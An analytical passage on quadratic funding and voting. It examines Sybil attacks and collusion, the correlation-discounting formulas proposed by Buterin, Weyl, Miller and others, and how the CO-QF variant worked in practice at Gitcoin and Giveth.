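In a *Sybil attack*, one person poses as many people to gain more weight in the outcome. Miller and colleagues suggest treating a fake donor as someone with strong prosocial utility towards its creator, which makes the attack an extreme case of a tied group. The fake donors have no interests of their own and will never defect. If an attacker splits T dollars equally among m accounts, QF funds the project at mT dollars. Ten dollars spread over ten accounts therefore produce $100, the same as if ten real donors had given $1 each.

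Scaling down the subsidy does not remove the profit. Suppose the subsidy is scaled by 0.1 and someone gives $1 from each of 20 accounts to their own project. They get back their $20 plus a $38 subsidy. In a similar example, Buterin and colleagues calculated a return of $40 and concluded that a fraudster needs at least ten identities to profit. They left out most of the donations that their own formula passes on to the project, and when these are included, two identities are enough.

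QV has the same weakness. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates the cost of matching the honest vote in several cryptocurrency organisations that vote with tokens. At one of them, Uniswap, an attacker with many accounts would need about $74,900 under QV, less than a 4,000th of what they would need if each token carried one vote. The same money in a single account would buy only 0.38% of the necessary votes. Charging for accounts is only a partial remedy. If each costs c to open, the attacker does best by putting a further c into each, which yields 1/(2√c) votes per dollar however much they spend. Voting power is then proportional to money, which the square root was supposed to prevent.

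Identity checks can stop fake accounts, but they cannot stop real voters from colluding. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines a programme at Optimism, a blockchain network, in which voters cannot split their budgets among accounts. Two voters with different favourite projects can still gain by trading support. If each spends 100 credits on their own favourite, each project gets ten votes. If both split their credits evenly between the two projects, each project gets about 14.

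### Innocent and planned coordination

In 2023, Miller and colleagues concluded that "good" natural coordination is mathematically no different from "bad" planned coordination. Ten friends who give $4 each out of affection, ten conspirators who do so for profit, and one person who gives $4 from each of ten accounts all produce $400 of funding. They argued that preventing fraud is therefore not enough, and that the formula should take social connections into account.

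Motive still matters for penalties. Buterin and colleagues recommend audits and fines much larger than the fraud, but fining friends for caring about one another would be absurd. Withholding a subsidy is a milder response that organisers can use when they are unsure. In a round held in May and June 2026, for instance, flagged donations still reached the project but did not count towards its match, according to the Tor Project's *Funding distribution*.

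The size of the subsidy should depend mainly on how far donors already act for one another, whatever their reasons. If the formula treated the two devoted neighbours as a single donor, they would get no subsidy and would fund the lighting at $100, the best level. A Sybil attacker treated the same way would make no profit. But if the formula treated two selfish neighbours as one donor because they live on the same street, they would stop at $50. A formula that discounts tied donors therefore needs a measure of how strong their ties are, and sharing a group is only weak evidence of that.

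## Formulas that discount donors who share a group

From 2019 to 2022, Buterin, Weyl and several co-authors designed funding formulas that pay less when a project's donors have ties to one another. *Decentralized Society* (Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin, 2022) illustrates them with three donors, Abdu, Shou and Belle. Suppose each gives $1 to the same project. Under plain QF, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1)² = $9, of which $6 is subsidy, or $2 for each of the three pairs of donors. The subsidies below are the amounts before organisers scale them to fit a pool.

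### Estimating ties from joint donations

*Pairwise coordination subsidies* (Buterin, 2019) builds on the fact that QF's subsidy is a sum over pairs of donors. Each pair adds 2√(cᵢcⱼ), and a formula can reduce this amount for some pairs but not others. The amount should be paid in full for two strangers and fall to zero for two people who already act as one. Organisers rarely know how closely two donors are coordinated, so Buterin proposed inferring this from the donations.

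Let Jᵢⱼ be the joint giving of donors i and j, which is √(cᵢcⱼ) added up over every project in the round. *Pairwise Matching* multiplies the pair's usual subsidy by

M/(M + Jᵢⱼ),

where M is a number that the organisers choose. If M is 10 and the three donors give to nothing else, each pair has a joint giving of 1 and attracts 2 × 10/11 = $1.82. The total is $5.45, not much less than under plain QF.

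The formula cuts the subsidy for large joint gifts far more. Two people who give $100 each to one project attract $18.18 instead of $200, and they can never attract more than 2M, or $20, however much they give. Spreading their money across projects doesn't raise the total. If they each give $1 to ten projects, they attract $1 at each, or $10 in total, the same as if they each gave $10 to one project. Organisers can also lower M to stay within a budget. Setting it to 1 would cut the three donors' subsidy to $3, while a very large M gives nearly the same result as plain QF. Gitcoin used a pairwise limit for the official results of its seventh grants round, according to its reply to *Pairwise coordination subsidies*.

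The limit applies to each pair, so it gives little protection against one person using many accounts. If someone gives $1 from each of 100 accounts, the 4,950 pairs each have a joint giving of 1 and together receive $9,000 in matching funds, compared with $9,900 under plain QF. With n accounts, the match can reach up to n(n − 1)M. Buterin suggested a smaller M for pairs that include a poorly verified account, which would help only to the extent that the verification works.

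Another objection, from a participant in the discussion of Buterin's proposal, was that the formula would treat people who care about climate change as a clique, since they may give to the same climate projects without having met. Buterin conceded that the formula penalises strong, sincere preferences more than plain QF does. But he thought discounting close-knit groups was often a benefit, since they already have social pressure and other ways of getting members to contribute. He added that climate projects attract people from very different backgrounds, who might agree on little else.

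This is a good defence of discounting families and clubs, but a weaker one for discounting strangers who share the same priorities. Those strangers can't rely on social pressure, and their joint giving rises just as fast as a family's. Ohlhaver and colleagues present Pairwise Matching as a second-best method for organisers who have little outside information about who is coordinating. It limits what any one pair can take, though it doesn't produce the best level of funding.

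### One square root for each group

If organisers do know who belongs together, they can treat a group as a single donor. *Cluster Match* adds up a group's donations before taking the square root. Suppose Abdu and Shou are co-workers and Belle is not. The project then gets

(√(1 + 1) + √1)² = $5.83,

which includes a subsidy of $2.83. If Abdu and Shou coordinate perfectly, this is just the QF formula for two donors, one of whom is the pair, so the argument that QF reaches the best funding level still applies.

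Gitcoin's *wtf is cluster matching qf* gives an example in which four employees donate to a project because their company told them to. If each gives $1 and nobody else donates, plain QF adds $12 and Cluster Match adds nothing.

Most people belong to more than one group, so Ohlhaver and colleagues divide each person's donation equally among their groups. In their example, Abdu shares one group with Shou and another with Belle. Shou also belongs to a group that has no other donors in the round. The calculation is:

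| Group | Donations counted | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Abdu and Shou | ½ + ½ = 1 | 1.00 |
| Abdu and Belle | ½ + 1 = 1½ | 1.22 |
| Shou alone | ½ | 0.71 |

The roots add up to 2.93, so the project gets $8.60, of which $5.60 is subsidy. Oddly, the subsidy has almost doubled even though Belle now has a tie to Abdu that she lacked before. It is close to the $6 that three strangers would attract.

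The reason is that the two halves of a donation can attract a subsidy from each other. If Abdu were the only donor, the project would get (√½ + √½)² = $2, although plain QF would add nothing to a single person's dollar. A lone donor who belongs to m groups and gives x attracts (m − 1)x in subsidy, the same amount a fraudster would attract under plain QF by splitting x among m fake accounts. Someone with five memberships could therefore turn a $10 donation into $50 for the project without creating any fake accounts.

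### A weight for each donor

Cluster Match treats two members of the same group as completely united, unless they have other memberships. *Offset Match* is meant to handle weaker ties. It gives each donor i a weight wᵢ and funds the project at

F = (√(w₁c₁) + √(w₂c₂) + … + √(wₙcₙ))².

Let αᵢⱼ again be the weight that person i gives to person j's benefit. The donors' weights must satisfy one equation for each person j:

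wⱼ + Σ αᵢⱼwᵢ = 1,

where the sum covers everyone except j. People whose benefit matters a lot to other donors tend to get low weights, because those donors' gifts already reflect it.

These equations correct the overshooting that social ties cause under plain QF. Let S be the sum of the weighted roots, so that F = S². Donor i gives until Uᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ/(S√wᵢ), where Uᵢ includes the donor's concern for others. Multiplying both sides by wᵢ gives

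wᵢUᵢ′(F) = √(wᵢcᵢ)/S.

The right-hand sides add up to 1 across all donors, so the left-hand sides do too. In the sum of the left-hand sides, person j's own value for another dollar, Vⱼ′(F), appears with weight wⱼ and again with weight αᵢⱼwᵢ for each donor i who cares about j. The equations make these weights add up to 1 for each j, so the sum of the left-hand sides equals the sum of the Vⱼ′(F). The Vⱼ′(F) therefore add up to 1, which is the condition for the best funding level.

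For the two neighbours who share an unlit path, the best level was $100. Offset Match reaches it whatever the strength of their tie:

| Weight each gives to the other's benefit | Offset weight | Each neighbour gives | Subsidy | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $25.00 | $50 | $100 |
| ½ | ⅔ | $37.50 | $25 | $100 |
| 1 | ½ | $50.00 | $0 | $100 |

Ohlhaver and colleagues apply the method to the three donors with overlapping groups. They assume that Abdu and Belle each count half of the other's benefit, and that Abdu and Shou each count a quarter. The equations are

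- for Abdu, w(Abdu) + w(Belle)/2 + w(Shou)/4 = 1
- for Belle, w(Belle) + w(Abdu)/2 = 1
- for Shou, w(Shou) + w(Abdu)/4 = 1.

The solution gives Abdu a weight of 4/11, Belle 9/11 and Shou 10/11. Abdu has the most ties and so the least weight. The square roots of the weights add up to 2.46, so the subsidy is 2.46² − 3, or about $3.06.

Offset Match can leave a project with less than its donors gave. If Abdu is the only donor and gives a dollar, the project receives 4/11 of it, about 36 cents, unless the organisers rule out negative subsidies. Ohlhaver and colleagues acknowledge that some people would do better to donate outside the system.

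The general formula in *Decentralized Society* can also produce weights that make no sense. It calculates ties from memberships by dividing the number of groups that i and j share by the number that i belongs to. This doesn't reproduce the halves and quarters in the worked example, which fit division by both people's numbers of groups. For the same three donors, the general formula gives Belle and Shou weights of 2 and Abdu a weight of −2, which has no real square root.

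Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2022), in *Beyond Collusion Resistance*, examined when the equations have a solution. One always exists if every donor also belongs to a group of one. In this round, Shou effectively already does. If Abdu and Belle are each given such a group too, Belle and Shou have weights of 1 and Abdu has a weight of 0. The project then gets $4 whether or not Abdu donates, and his dollar only replaces a dollar of subsidy. Miller and his co-authors considered this a basic defect, because people have no reason to give money that makes no difference.

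### A definition of collusion resistance

Miller and colleagues built their definition of *collusion resistance* by extending plain QF's square-root limit on a single donor's subsidy to groups. It has three parts:

1. If one donor gives x and everyone else's donations stay fixed, the subsidy grows no faster than √x.
2. If the members of a group increase their donations together, the subsidy grows no faster than the square root of the increase.
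3. If x new members join a group and each gives y, the subsidy grows no faster than √x and no faster than √y.

"No faster than √x" means that once x is large, the subsidy stays below some fixed, possibly large, multiple of √x.

Pairwise Matching meets the limits for a donor and for an existing group, since no pair can attract more than 2M. It fails the limit for new members, as in the example with 100 accounts. Cluster Match fails the limit for a single donor, because someone who belongs to two groups and gives x attracts a subsidy of x. It also fails the limit for an existing group. If ten people belong to the same firm and the same choir, and each gives c, their subsidy is 10c. Offset Match fails for groups too, though by less. With the weights above, Abdu and Belle together attract 3c/11 if each gives c and Shou gives nothing.

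This last failure shows that resisting collusion and funding projects at the best level are different goals. When each neighbour counted half of the other's benefit, Offset Match produced the right amount of lighting, but its subsidy was 2c/3 when each gave c, which grows faster than the square-root limit allows. People with partial ties still tend to free-ride somewhat, and a subsidy that rises in proportion to their donations can correct this. The square-root limit protects the pool from groups that coordinate, but it underfunds some groups that coordinate only slightly.

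### Connection-Oriented Cluster Match

Miller, Weyl and Erichsen designed *Connection-Oriented Cluster Match* (COCM) to meet their definition. Like Cluster Match, this first version of COCM adds up donations within groups, but it never matches a group's donations with themselves. It works on two different groups at a time and takes an extra square root of donations from people connected to the other group.

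Donor i has a connection to group h if i belongs to h, or if i shares any group with a member of h. The *connection term* is

K(i, h) = √cᵢ if i has a connection to h, and cᵢ otherwise.

Let nᵢ be the number of groups that i belongs to. When the formula compares group g with group h, g's support is

S(g, h) = the sum of K(i, h)/nᵢ over all members i of g.

The subsidy is then

2 × the sum of √(S(g, h) × S(h, g)) over all pairs of different groups,

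and the project also keeps all its direct donations, so no donation is ever wasted. If every person is in a group of one, the result is the same as under plain QF.

Lexicon's *Plural Voting Model*, a guide to a voting tool that uses this formula, has a worked example that also applies to donations. Three people give 4 each. At first, two of them form one group and the third is alone in another. Nobody has a connection to the other group, so the subsidy is 2√(8 × 4) = 11.3, compared with 24 under plain QF. If the second person also joins the third person's group, everyone has a connection to both groups, so each donation of 4 is reduced to 2, and the second person's 2 is split between the groups. Each group's support is then 2 + 1 = 3, and the subsidy falls to 2√(3 × 3) = 6. Under Cluster Match, the subsidy would instead rise slightly, from 11.3 to 12.

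Miller and colleagues prove that when every member of a group g gives x, the group's returns grow only with √x. The number of pairs of groups is fixed, so if no pair's contribution grows faster than √x, the total doesn't either. It is therefore enough to prove this limit for any two groups, h₁ and h₂.

1. If no member of g belongs to h₁ or h₂, the contribution from this pair doesn't depend on x.
2. If g has members in h₁ but not in h₂, the support of h₁ grows at most in proportion to x while the support of h₂ stays fixed. The square root of their product grows no faster than √x.
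3. If g has members in both, each of its members in h₁ shares the group g with somebody in h₂, and so has a connection to h₂. The extra square root therefore applies to all of them, and the same is true in the other direction. Each side's support grows at most like √x, so the square root of the product also grows like √(√x × √x) = √x.

Cluster Match fails in the third case, where both sides grow in proportion to x and so does the square root of their product. A similar argument applies to a single donor.

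The table applies all the formulas to the three donors. In the last two columns, they have the overlapping groups described above.

| Formula | Abdu and Shou are co-workers, $1 each | Overlapping groups, $1 each | Overlapping groups, $4 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain QF | $6.00 | $6.00 | $24.00 |
| Pairwise Matching (M = 10) | $5.45 | $5.45 | $17.14 |
| Cluster Match | $2.83 | $5.60 | $22.38 |
| Offset Match | $2.83 | $3.06 | $12.23 |
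| First COCM | $2.83 | $5.60 | $12.20 |

When everyone gives $1, the first COCM has no advantage over Cluster Match, because the square root of 1 is 1. The extra root also makes the result depend on the currency unit, which is a practical flaw. In Lexicon's example with two overlapping groups, three people who give $4 each attract a $6 subsidy. If the organisers calculate in cents, each donation is 400, the extra root reduces it to 20, and the subsidy is 60 cents. Plain QF gives $24 either way. Scaling the subsidies to fit a pool doesn't fix this, because the unit changes how the pool is divided between projects whose donors have ties and projects whose donors don't.

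The extra root turns the discount into a bonus when donations are below one unit. If the same three people give 1 cent each and the organisers calculate in dollars, they attract 30 cents, five times as much as three strangers would under plain QF. The proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only how the subsidy grows when donations are large.

The limit for new members also has an exception, because it holds only for people who join one group and belong to no other. If x newcomers all belong to the same two groups and each gives $1, the formula adds x dollars, so the subsidy grows in proportion to their number. For 100 such people, it adds $100, while plain QF would add $9,900. According to the 2022 paper, COCM meets all three parts of the definition, but the version of the proof published in 2025 covers only single donors and existing groups. By then Gitcoin had replaced the formula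 with one that has no extra root.

### Two less developed designs

The 2022 paper also proposed *Squared Cluster Match*, a response to Cluster Match's trouble with overlapping groups, and *Eigen Match*, which starts from a network of ties between people. Miller and colleagues wrote in January 2023 that both showed promise but were less developed than COCM, and that Eigen Match excited them most. In *plural-qf*, tkgshn adapted Miller's program, and the adapted version can calculate Squared Cluster Match but not Eigen Match.

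Eigen Match uses the *eigenvectors* of the network. An eigenvector assigns each person a number so that the sum of their neighbours' numbers equals their own number times a constant, which is the same for everyone. Suppose Abdu has ties to Belle and Shou, who have no tie to each other. One eigenvector, with a constant of √2, assigns √2 to Abdu and 1 to each of the others, which marks Abdu as the most central of the three. Another, with a constant of 0, assigns 0 to Abdu, 1 to Belle and −1 to Shou, which separates Belle from Shou.

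The idea, untested in the 2022 paper, was to treat these patterns as groups, and perhaps to combine the strengths of Cluster Match and Offset Match. Organisers would no longer have to decide where one group ends and another begins, but they would still have to know who has ties to whom.

### What the organisers need to know

The results for Cluster Match, Offset Match and COCM assume that the organisers have an accurate record of people's groups or ties. Ohlhaver and colleagues hoped to get one from "soulbound tokens", digital records of memberships and credentials that people cannot transfer. But people may have reasons to hide real memberships or invent false ones, and leaving out a single important tie can remove most of the protection. If two conspirators appear in separate, unconnected groups and each gives c, both Cluster Match and COCM add 2c, just as plain QF would, and there is no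 limit on what the pair can take. Pairwise Matching keeps its limit of 2M even if the organisers know nothing about the pair.

The cost of an honest mistake about ties depends on its size. Suppose each of the two neighbours gives weight t to the other's benefit, but the organisers believe the weight is a and set Offset Match accordingly. The lighting then gets

F = 100 × (1 + t)/(1 + a) dollars.

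If the organisers know nothing about the neighbours and guess that a is ½, funding is $67 if the neighbours are selfish, which loses about $7 of net benefit compared with the ideal. If they fully count each other's benefit, funding is $133 and the loss is about $5. Plain QF loses nothing if they are selfish but $31 if they fully count each other's benefit, and treating them as one donor loses $19 if they are selfish. A moderate discount based on a rough guess can therefore be a good compromise when donors are honest.

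It is much less useful against fraud. If one person controls both accounts and the organisers still assume a tie of ½, she gets back $8 for every $6 she donates to her own project, and she can repeat this with as much money as she has.

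## Cross-group matching at Gitcoin

Gitcoin supports open-source software and other public goods, many of them connected with the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. It held its first QF round in February 2019, with about 200 donors and a subsidy pool of $25,000, as its founder Kevin Owocki recalls in *gtc retrospective* (2026). In late 2023 it introduced CO-QF, a formula that gives larger subsidies to projects supported by different groups of donors. Its rounds are the best-documented use of a correlation discount to distribute real money.

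Miller and colleagues interviewed eight people who managed rounds at Gitcoin, and six complained that QF had become a popularity contest. One manager said donors had no time to read every description, so a project's success depended on how many people could recall its name. Another said some teams were better at marketing than at building. But the first manager also said that heavily promoted projects that delivered nothing tended to lose their supporters after a round or two.

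### Results that were too even

Gitcoin initially tried the first version of COCM, which takes an extra square root of a donation if the donor has any connection to the other group in a pair. Miller and colleagues found that Gitcoin's groups often overlapped so much that the formula took the extra root of every donation.

This narrows the gap between the subsidies of large and small projects. Suppose everyone is connected, and two projects have the same donors, who each give $100 to one and $1 to the other. The first project's subsidy is 100 times as large under QF but only ten times as large under the first COCM. Extra donors also raise the subsidy less. If a project has ten times as many donors from every group, its subsidy grows about a hundredfold under QF and tenfold under the first COCM.

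Gitcoin's employees, round managers and grantees distrusted the even results because they couldn't see whether or how the formula favoured good projects. The evidence for this comes only from casual conversations, since Miller and his co-authors did no interviews about the first design.

Miller had already suggested a more gradual version in a reply to tkgshn's *How Much Does Plural QF Reduce Collusion Compared to Normal QF?* The formula could move smoothly from a full donation to its square root as the donor's ties to the other group became closer, instead of switching abruptly between the two. The version Gitcoin adopted, CO-QF, drops the extra square root and ignores some donors instead.

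### The CO-QF algorithm

CO-QF needs each donor's contribution cᵢ to a project, a list of groups, and a weight w(i, g) for donor i's membership of group g. Each donor's weights add up to 1, so people don't gain extra weight by joining more groups. For each project, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Set the subsidy to zero.
2. Choose two groups, g and h.
3. Add up cᵢ × w(i, g) for all donors who belong to g but not to h. Call the total A.
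4. Add up cⱼ × w(j, h) for all donors who belong to h but not to g. Call the total B.
5. Add √(A × B) to the subsidy.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every choice of g and h, in both orders.

Each pair of different groups comes up twice, so it adds 2√(A × B). When g and h are the same group, A and B are both zero. If every donor is in a group of one, the result is the same as under QF. Gitcoin then scales the subsidies to fit the pool, as it did under QF.

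Suppose two projects, P and Q, each have four donors who give $1. All of P's donors come from one group, while Q has two donors from that group and two from another. Nobody belongs to both groups, and the pool is $100.

| | Project P | Project Q |
|---|---|---|
| Donations from the first group | $4 | $2 |
| Donations from the second group | $0 | $2 |
| Raw subsidy under QF | 4² − 4 = $12 | 4² − 4 = $12 |
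| Raw subsidy under CO-QF | 2√(4 × 0) = $0 | 2√(2 × 2) = $4 |
| Share of the pool under QF | $50 | $50 |
| Share of the pool under CO-QF | $0 | $100 |

Q receives the whole pool even though both projects have the same number of donors and raised the same amount. Most Gitcoin rounds cap the share of the pool that one project can receive, which makes such results less extreme.

The first donor from a second group greatly increases a project's subsidy. If one of P's four donors came from the second group, P's raw subsidy would be 2√(3 × 1) = $3.46, and its share of the pool would rise from $0 to $46. P would therefore have a strong reason to recruit one outsider but much less reason to recruit another, which creates a risk of tokenism.

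When groups are separate, as here, CO-QF gives the same funding as Cluster Match. All the weights are 1 and no donor drops out in steps 3 and 4, so A and B are the two groups' total donations, S(g) and S(h). To set a project's funding, Cluster Match adds the square roots of the groups' total donations and squares the sum. Expanding that square gives the direct donations plus 2√(S(g) × S(h)) for each pair of groups, as in CO-QF.

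### Donors with more than one group

The two rules differ when groups overlap, because a donor who belongs to both groups in a pair is not counted on either side of that pair. Abdu, Shou and Belle have the same overlapping groups as before, and each gives $1. Abdu and Shou each split their weight equally between two groups.

| Pair of groups | First side | Second side | Added subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
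| Abdu and Shou / Abdu and Belle | Shou, ½ | Belle, 1 | $1.41 |
| Abdu and Shou / Shou alone | Abdu, ½ | Nobody, 0 | $0.00 |
| Abdu and Belle / Shou alone | Abdu and Belle, 1½ | Shou, ½ | $1.73 |

The total is $3.15, compared with $5.60 under both Cluster Match and the first COCM. It is close to Offset Match's $3.06, although CO-QF doesn't require anyone to estimate how much the donors care about one another.

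CO-QF also fixes two faults of the earlier formulas. A lone donor can no longer attract a subsidy by belonging to several groups, because the two halves of a donation never match each other. If everyone gives four times as much, the subsidy is four times as large, so the result is the same whether the organisers calculate in dollars or cents.

The change removed the guarantee that a group's subsidy would grow no faster than the square root of its donations. Suppose two co-workers each give c dollars to a project. One also belongs to a choir and the other to a chess club, and each divides their weight equally between work and hobby. The pairing of the choir with the chess club adds c dollars, and no other pair adds anything. This subsidy is half of what QF would pay, but it grows in proportion to what the co-workers give, without limit. The guarantee for a single donor still holds as long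 as the groups and weights stay fixed.

The formula ignores people who belong to both groups, so in the example of P and Q, where only two groups are listed, a fifth donor who belonged to both would add nothing to either project's subsidy. The formula doesn't count that donor's support as evidence of agreement between the groups. This is odd, because someone who belongs to both may be unusually well placed to judge what would benefit both. Such people are also typical, on Simmel's view of the individual as an intersection of social circles.

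Such donors would also gain from hiding a membership. If the fifth donor gives $1 to P and reports both memberships, P's raw subsidy stays at zero. If she hides her membership of the first group, the subsidy rises to 2√(4 × 1) = $4. Miller noticed this problem in the first COCM. He wrote in tkgshn's thread that he was changing the algorithm so that claiming another membership would always help, but the published version of CO-QF does not achieve this.

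### Finding the groups

A company that used CO-QF could treat its departments as groups, and a town could use its neighbourhoods. But Gitcoin knew little about its donors, and asking them for more information would have made donating more cumbersome. One early idea was to group donors by their stamps from Gitcoin Passport, an identity service where users collect stamps as evidence that they are real and distinct people.

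Gitcoin also looked at two public sources of membership records. POAP, the Proof of Attendance Protocol, mostly records who attended events, and Guild mostly records who belongs to organisations. About 20% of Gitcoin's donors had any record in either, which was too few.

Gitcoin then tried grouping donors by their donations, putting two donors in the same group if they had given to exactly the same set of projects in the round. Miller and colleagues explain that this was easy to game. Suppose someone controls ten accounts, and each gives $1 to her project and one cent to a different other project. All ten accounts then have different donation patterns, so they count as ten separate groups and attract a raw subsidy of $90, as they would under QF. The extra donations cost her ten cents in total. In a round with 20 projects, more than 500,000 patterns include any given project, so she is unlikely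 to run out of different patterns.

The scheme Gitcoin finally chose treats each project's donors as a group. A donor's weight in a group is the share of their total donations that went to that project. Someone who gives $6 to one project and $4 to another has a weight of 0.6 in the first group and 0.4 in the second.

This makes the attack with one-cent donations nearly worthless. Each account has a weight of only about 0.01 in the group that sets it apart from the others, so the ten accounts attract 89 cents instead of $90. If each account instead gives a full dollar to another project, with no two choosing the same one, they attract $45, but half of their money goes to those other projects. An attacker who also controlled those projects would get that half back, which is one reason Gitcoin's manual vetting of projects matters.

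The scheme has a drastic effect on donors who support a single project. Everyone who gives to P is in P's group, so nobody outside the group has given to P, and any pair that includes it adds nothing. P's whole subsidy comes from pairs of *other* projects' groups. As the algorithm is written, a donor who gives only to P therefore adds nothing to P's subsidy, however much she gives. If she gives x dollars to P and q dollars elsewhere, at most

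xq/(x + q)

dollars of her donation count towards P's match. This is always less than q, so a donor who gives $1,000 to P and $5 to another project has less than $5 counted.

Single-project donors may still have had some effect in the actual rounds. In a reply to a disappointed grantee in Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), an organiser described these donors' effect under this rule as "significantly dampened" rather than zero.

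The scheme also penalises people who independently reach the same conclusion, because the formula doesn't account for why people agree, as with the villagers near the polluting plant. Suppose four donors study every application separately, agree on the best three projects, and give $1 to each. If these projects have no other donors, QF gives each a raw subsidy of $12, and CO-QF gives them all zero. One of the round managers Miller interviewed said this had happened. People who had watched projects deliver round after round came to the same view of them, and would then "start getting penalized".

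People new to the platform may lose out too. A commenter on *gtc retrospective* had raised money through several Gitcoin rounds for an organisation tied to a different cryptocurrency network, and many of its supporters were not regular Ethereum users. He felt that the matching algorithms penalised the project for trying to build links from outside. He doesn't say which formulas were in use, but one that treats projects as groups would penalise supporters who came for a single cause. A rule meant to reward links between communities can thus favour well-connected regulars over newcomers.

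### What round managers chose

Round managers could choose QF, CO-QF or a hybrid. The hybrid was a weighted average of the two subsidies, with CO-QF counting for a quarter, a half or three quarters. According to Miller and colleagues, Gitcoin hosted 38 rounds that distributed about $4.5 million in the year and a half after it introduced CO-QF. The 32 rounds that used CO-QF or the hybrid distributed about $4 million of that.

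The paper's abstract gives an adoption rate of 89%, and its introduction applies this figure to the number of rounds. But 89% is the share of the money, and the adoption rate by number of rounds is 84% (32 out of 38).

Either figure shows that most managers preferred to give cross-group agreement some weight. They may have valued advantages that don't depend on whether the formula picks better projects. *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*, which covers the platform's twentieth round of grants, credits the formula with a "large (though not complete)" effect against Sybil attacks. Organisers had previously removed suspicious donors by methods they didn't disclose. With CO-QF they could stop doing this, publish all the code behind the results and pay projects sooner, as Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results* explains.

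Some managers chose the hybrid because CO-QF was too harsh. According to Gitcoin, organisers of a research round run with OpenCivics found that CO-QF penalised grantees who had mobilised their own supporters, so they averaged the two formulas with equal weight.

### What they said

The eight managers Miller interviewed were volunteers. He and his co-authors excluded Gitcoin employees, who might have wanted to praise the platform, and donors and grantees, who might have favoured whichever formula paid their own projects more. They also avoided interviewing people they had consulted about the design. Each interview lasted 15 minutes to an hour and used open questions about what the manager liked and disliked.

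All eight thought CO-QF distributed money better than QF. Five said it gave a clearer signal of which projects would benefit the community, and three called it fairer. One said managers now told grantees to "just do the right thing" instead of trying to game the system.

Half of the managers worried that CO-QF gave people less reason to take part. Under QF, a one-dollar donation might attract $100 in subsidy, so grantees worked hard to recruit supporters, whereas under CO-QF a donation might attract nothing. One manager said it was "deterring the overall growth" of the platform. Two others thought it encouraged wider participation, because donors had to support several projects to attract a match and grantees began to look beyond their own projects.

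The paper gives no figures for donor numbers before and after the change, so it can't settle this disagreement. Miller and his co-authors think the loss of excitement is mainly a problem for platforms that use funding rounds to build a community. That seems too narrow, because any fund that relies on voluntary donations to guide its spending will work less well if donors stay away.

Eight interviews are enough to discover what managers cared about, but too few to estimate how common each opinion was. The authors also had a stake in the answers because they had designed CO-QF. The paper discloses that one of them worked part-time at Gitcoin while designing the second version and doing part of the research.

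The greatest gap is that nobody measured the projects' value independently. A manager who says CO-QF "cuts through the noise" is comparing its results with his own opinion of the projects. In a stronger test, outside reviewers would score projects without knowing how much each had received, and the scores would then be compared with each formula's results. *AI ImpactQF + Regen Coordination Global GG23 Retrospective* describes a later round whose organisers collected part of what this test needs, basing half of each project's match on CO-QF and half on a separate evaluation of its impact.

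### The simulations

Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 people in five groups of five, who donate to a single project with an unlimited subsidy. Person i values funding of F dollars at βᵢ ln(F + 1), where βᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The groups differ in how much they like the project, with βᵢ centred on 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each person also gives a total weight of B to everyone else's benefit, so at B = 2 people care twice as much about the other 24 combined as about themselves.

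The simulations varied B from 0.1 to 2, along with the spread of values within groups and the extent to which people cared mainly about their own group. Each setting was run 50 times, calculating what people would give once nobody could gain by changing their donation. The paper reports that CO-QF produced more welfare than either QF or plain donations at every level of B tested, and that it made little difference whether people's ties matched their groups.

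The first result is hard to reconcile with the published formula when B is low. In the simplest case, all members of a group value the project equally. The 25 values add up to 12.5, so the best funding level is where F + 1 = 12.5. Under QF, everyone's concern for others raises funding to F + 1 = 12.5(1 + B). Under CO-QF, each group counts as one donor and its members free-ride on one another, so only one person's value per group affects the result. These five values add up to 2.5, so funding settles at F + 1 = 2.5(1 + B).

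| B | Funding under QF | Funding under CO-QF | Welfare under QF | Welfare under CO-QF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $12.75 | $1.75 | 99.7% | 54% |
| 0.5 | $17.75 | $2.75 | 94% | 69% |
| 1 | $24.00 | $4.00 | 81% | 80% |
| 1.5 | $30.25 | $5.25 | 64% | 88% |
| 2 | $36.50 | $6.50 | 44% | 93% |

Welfare is shown as a percentage of the maximum, which is reached at $11.50 of funding. In every row, QF spends too much and CO-QF spends too little. QF is better until people care about everyone else combined roughly as much as they care about themselves, and CO-QF is much better after that.

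More varied values within groups would help CO-QF, because the most enthusiastic member of each group would then set the group's donation. But at B = 0.1, QF already achieves 99.7% of the possible welfare, so no other rule could do noticeably better. It isn't clear why the simulations differ from this calculation. In both, CO-QF is better when ties are strong, and it doesn't matter whether those ties stay within groups.

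The simulations also have little bearing on how Gitcoin used the formula. The simulated groups don't overlap, which makes CO-QF the same as Cluster Match, and these groups come from outside the funding round. At Gitcoin, the groups overlapped heavily and depended on the donations. The simulated project also didn't compete with others for a limited pool, although managers had complained about QF because of such competition.

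### Giveth's trial

Giveth, another donation platform, had run six QF rounds when it decided to try CO-QF, which it calls COCM. It first recalculated results from past rounds and reported that the formula would have moved money from the top projects to the rest and left fewer projects with little or nothing.

The first live test, in May 2024, had 96 projects, 1,531 donors and a pool of $50,000. Project owners had had little time to learn about the new rule, so the organisers combined 80% of the CO-QF result with 20% of the QF result. Giveth's *Galactic Giving Round Results* (2024) reports that 73 projects received more than they would have under QF, 21 received less and two received the same. The next round used CO-QF alone to divide $40,000 among 75 environmental projects. Compared with QF, 58 projects gained and 15 lost, according to Giveth's *GIV-Earth Round Results & Wrap-up* (2024).

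Giveth presented these numbers as a benefit to most projects. But because the pool is fixed, any formula that takes money from a few leading projects and spreads it widely will produce more winners than losers, even if it picks the winners at random. The counts confirm that CO-QF evens out the results, but not that the money went to better projects or that the leading projects' support was narrow.

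One project owner complained that her team had spent weeks recruiting supporters, only to have their support "dampened" because "they didn't… diversify?" The organisers replied that she could encourage her community to support other projects they cared about. This advice may lead donors to discover good projects. But donors could also give to a second project only to unlock a match for the first, which would make their interests look broader than they are.

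Giveth later ran two QF rounds for Gitcoin in October 2025, with pools of $200,000 and $100,000. In the larger round, ten projects reached the cap of $10,000 each. Giveth's results imply that one had about 600 donors and another had 29. The organisers regard a high match per donor as a sign of a more diverse community. That may be correct, but it relies entirely on other donations in the same round to measure diversity.

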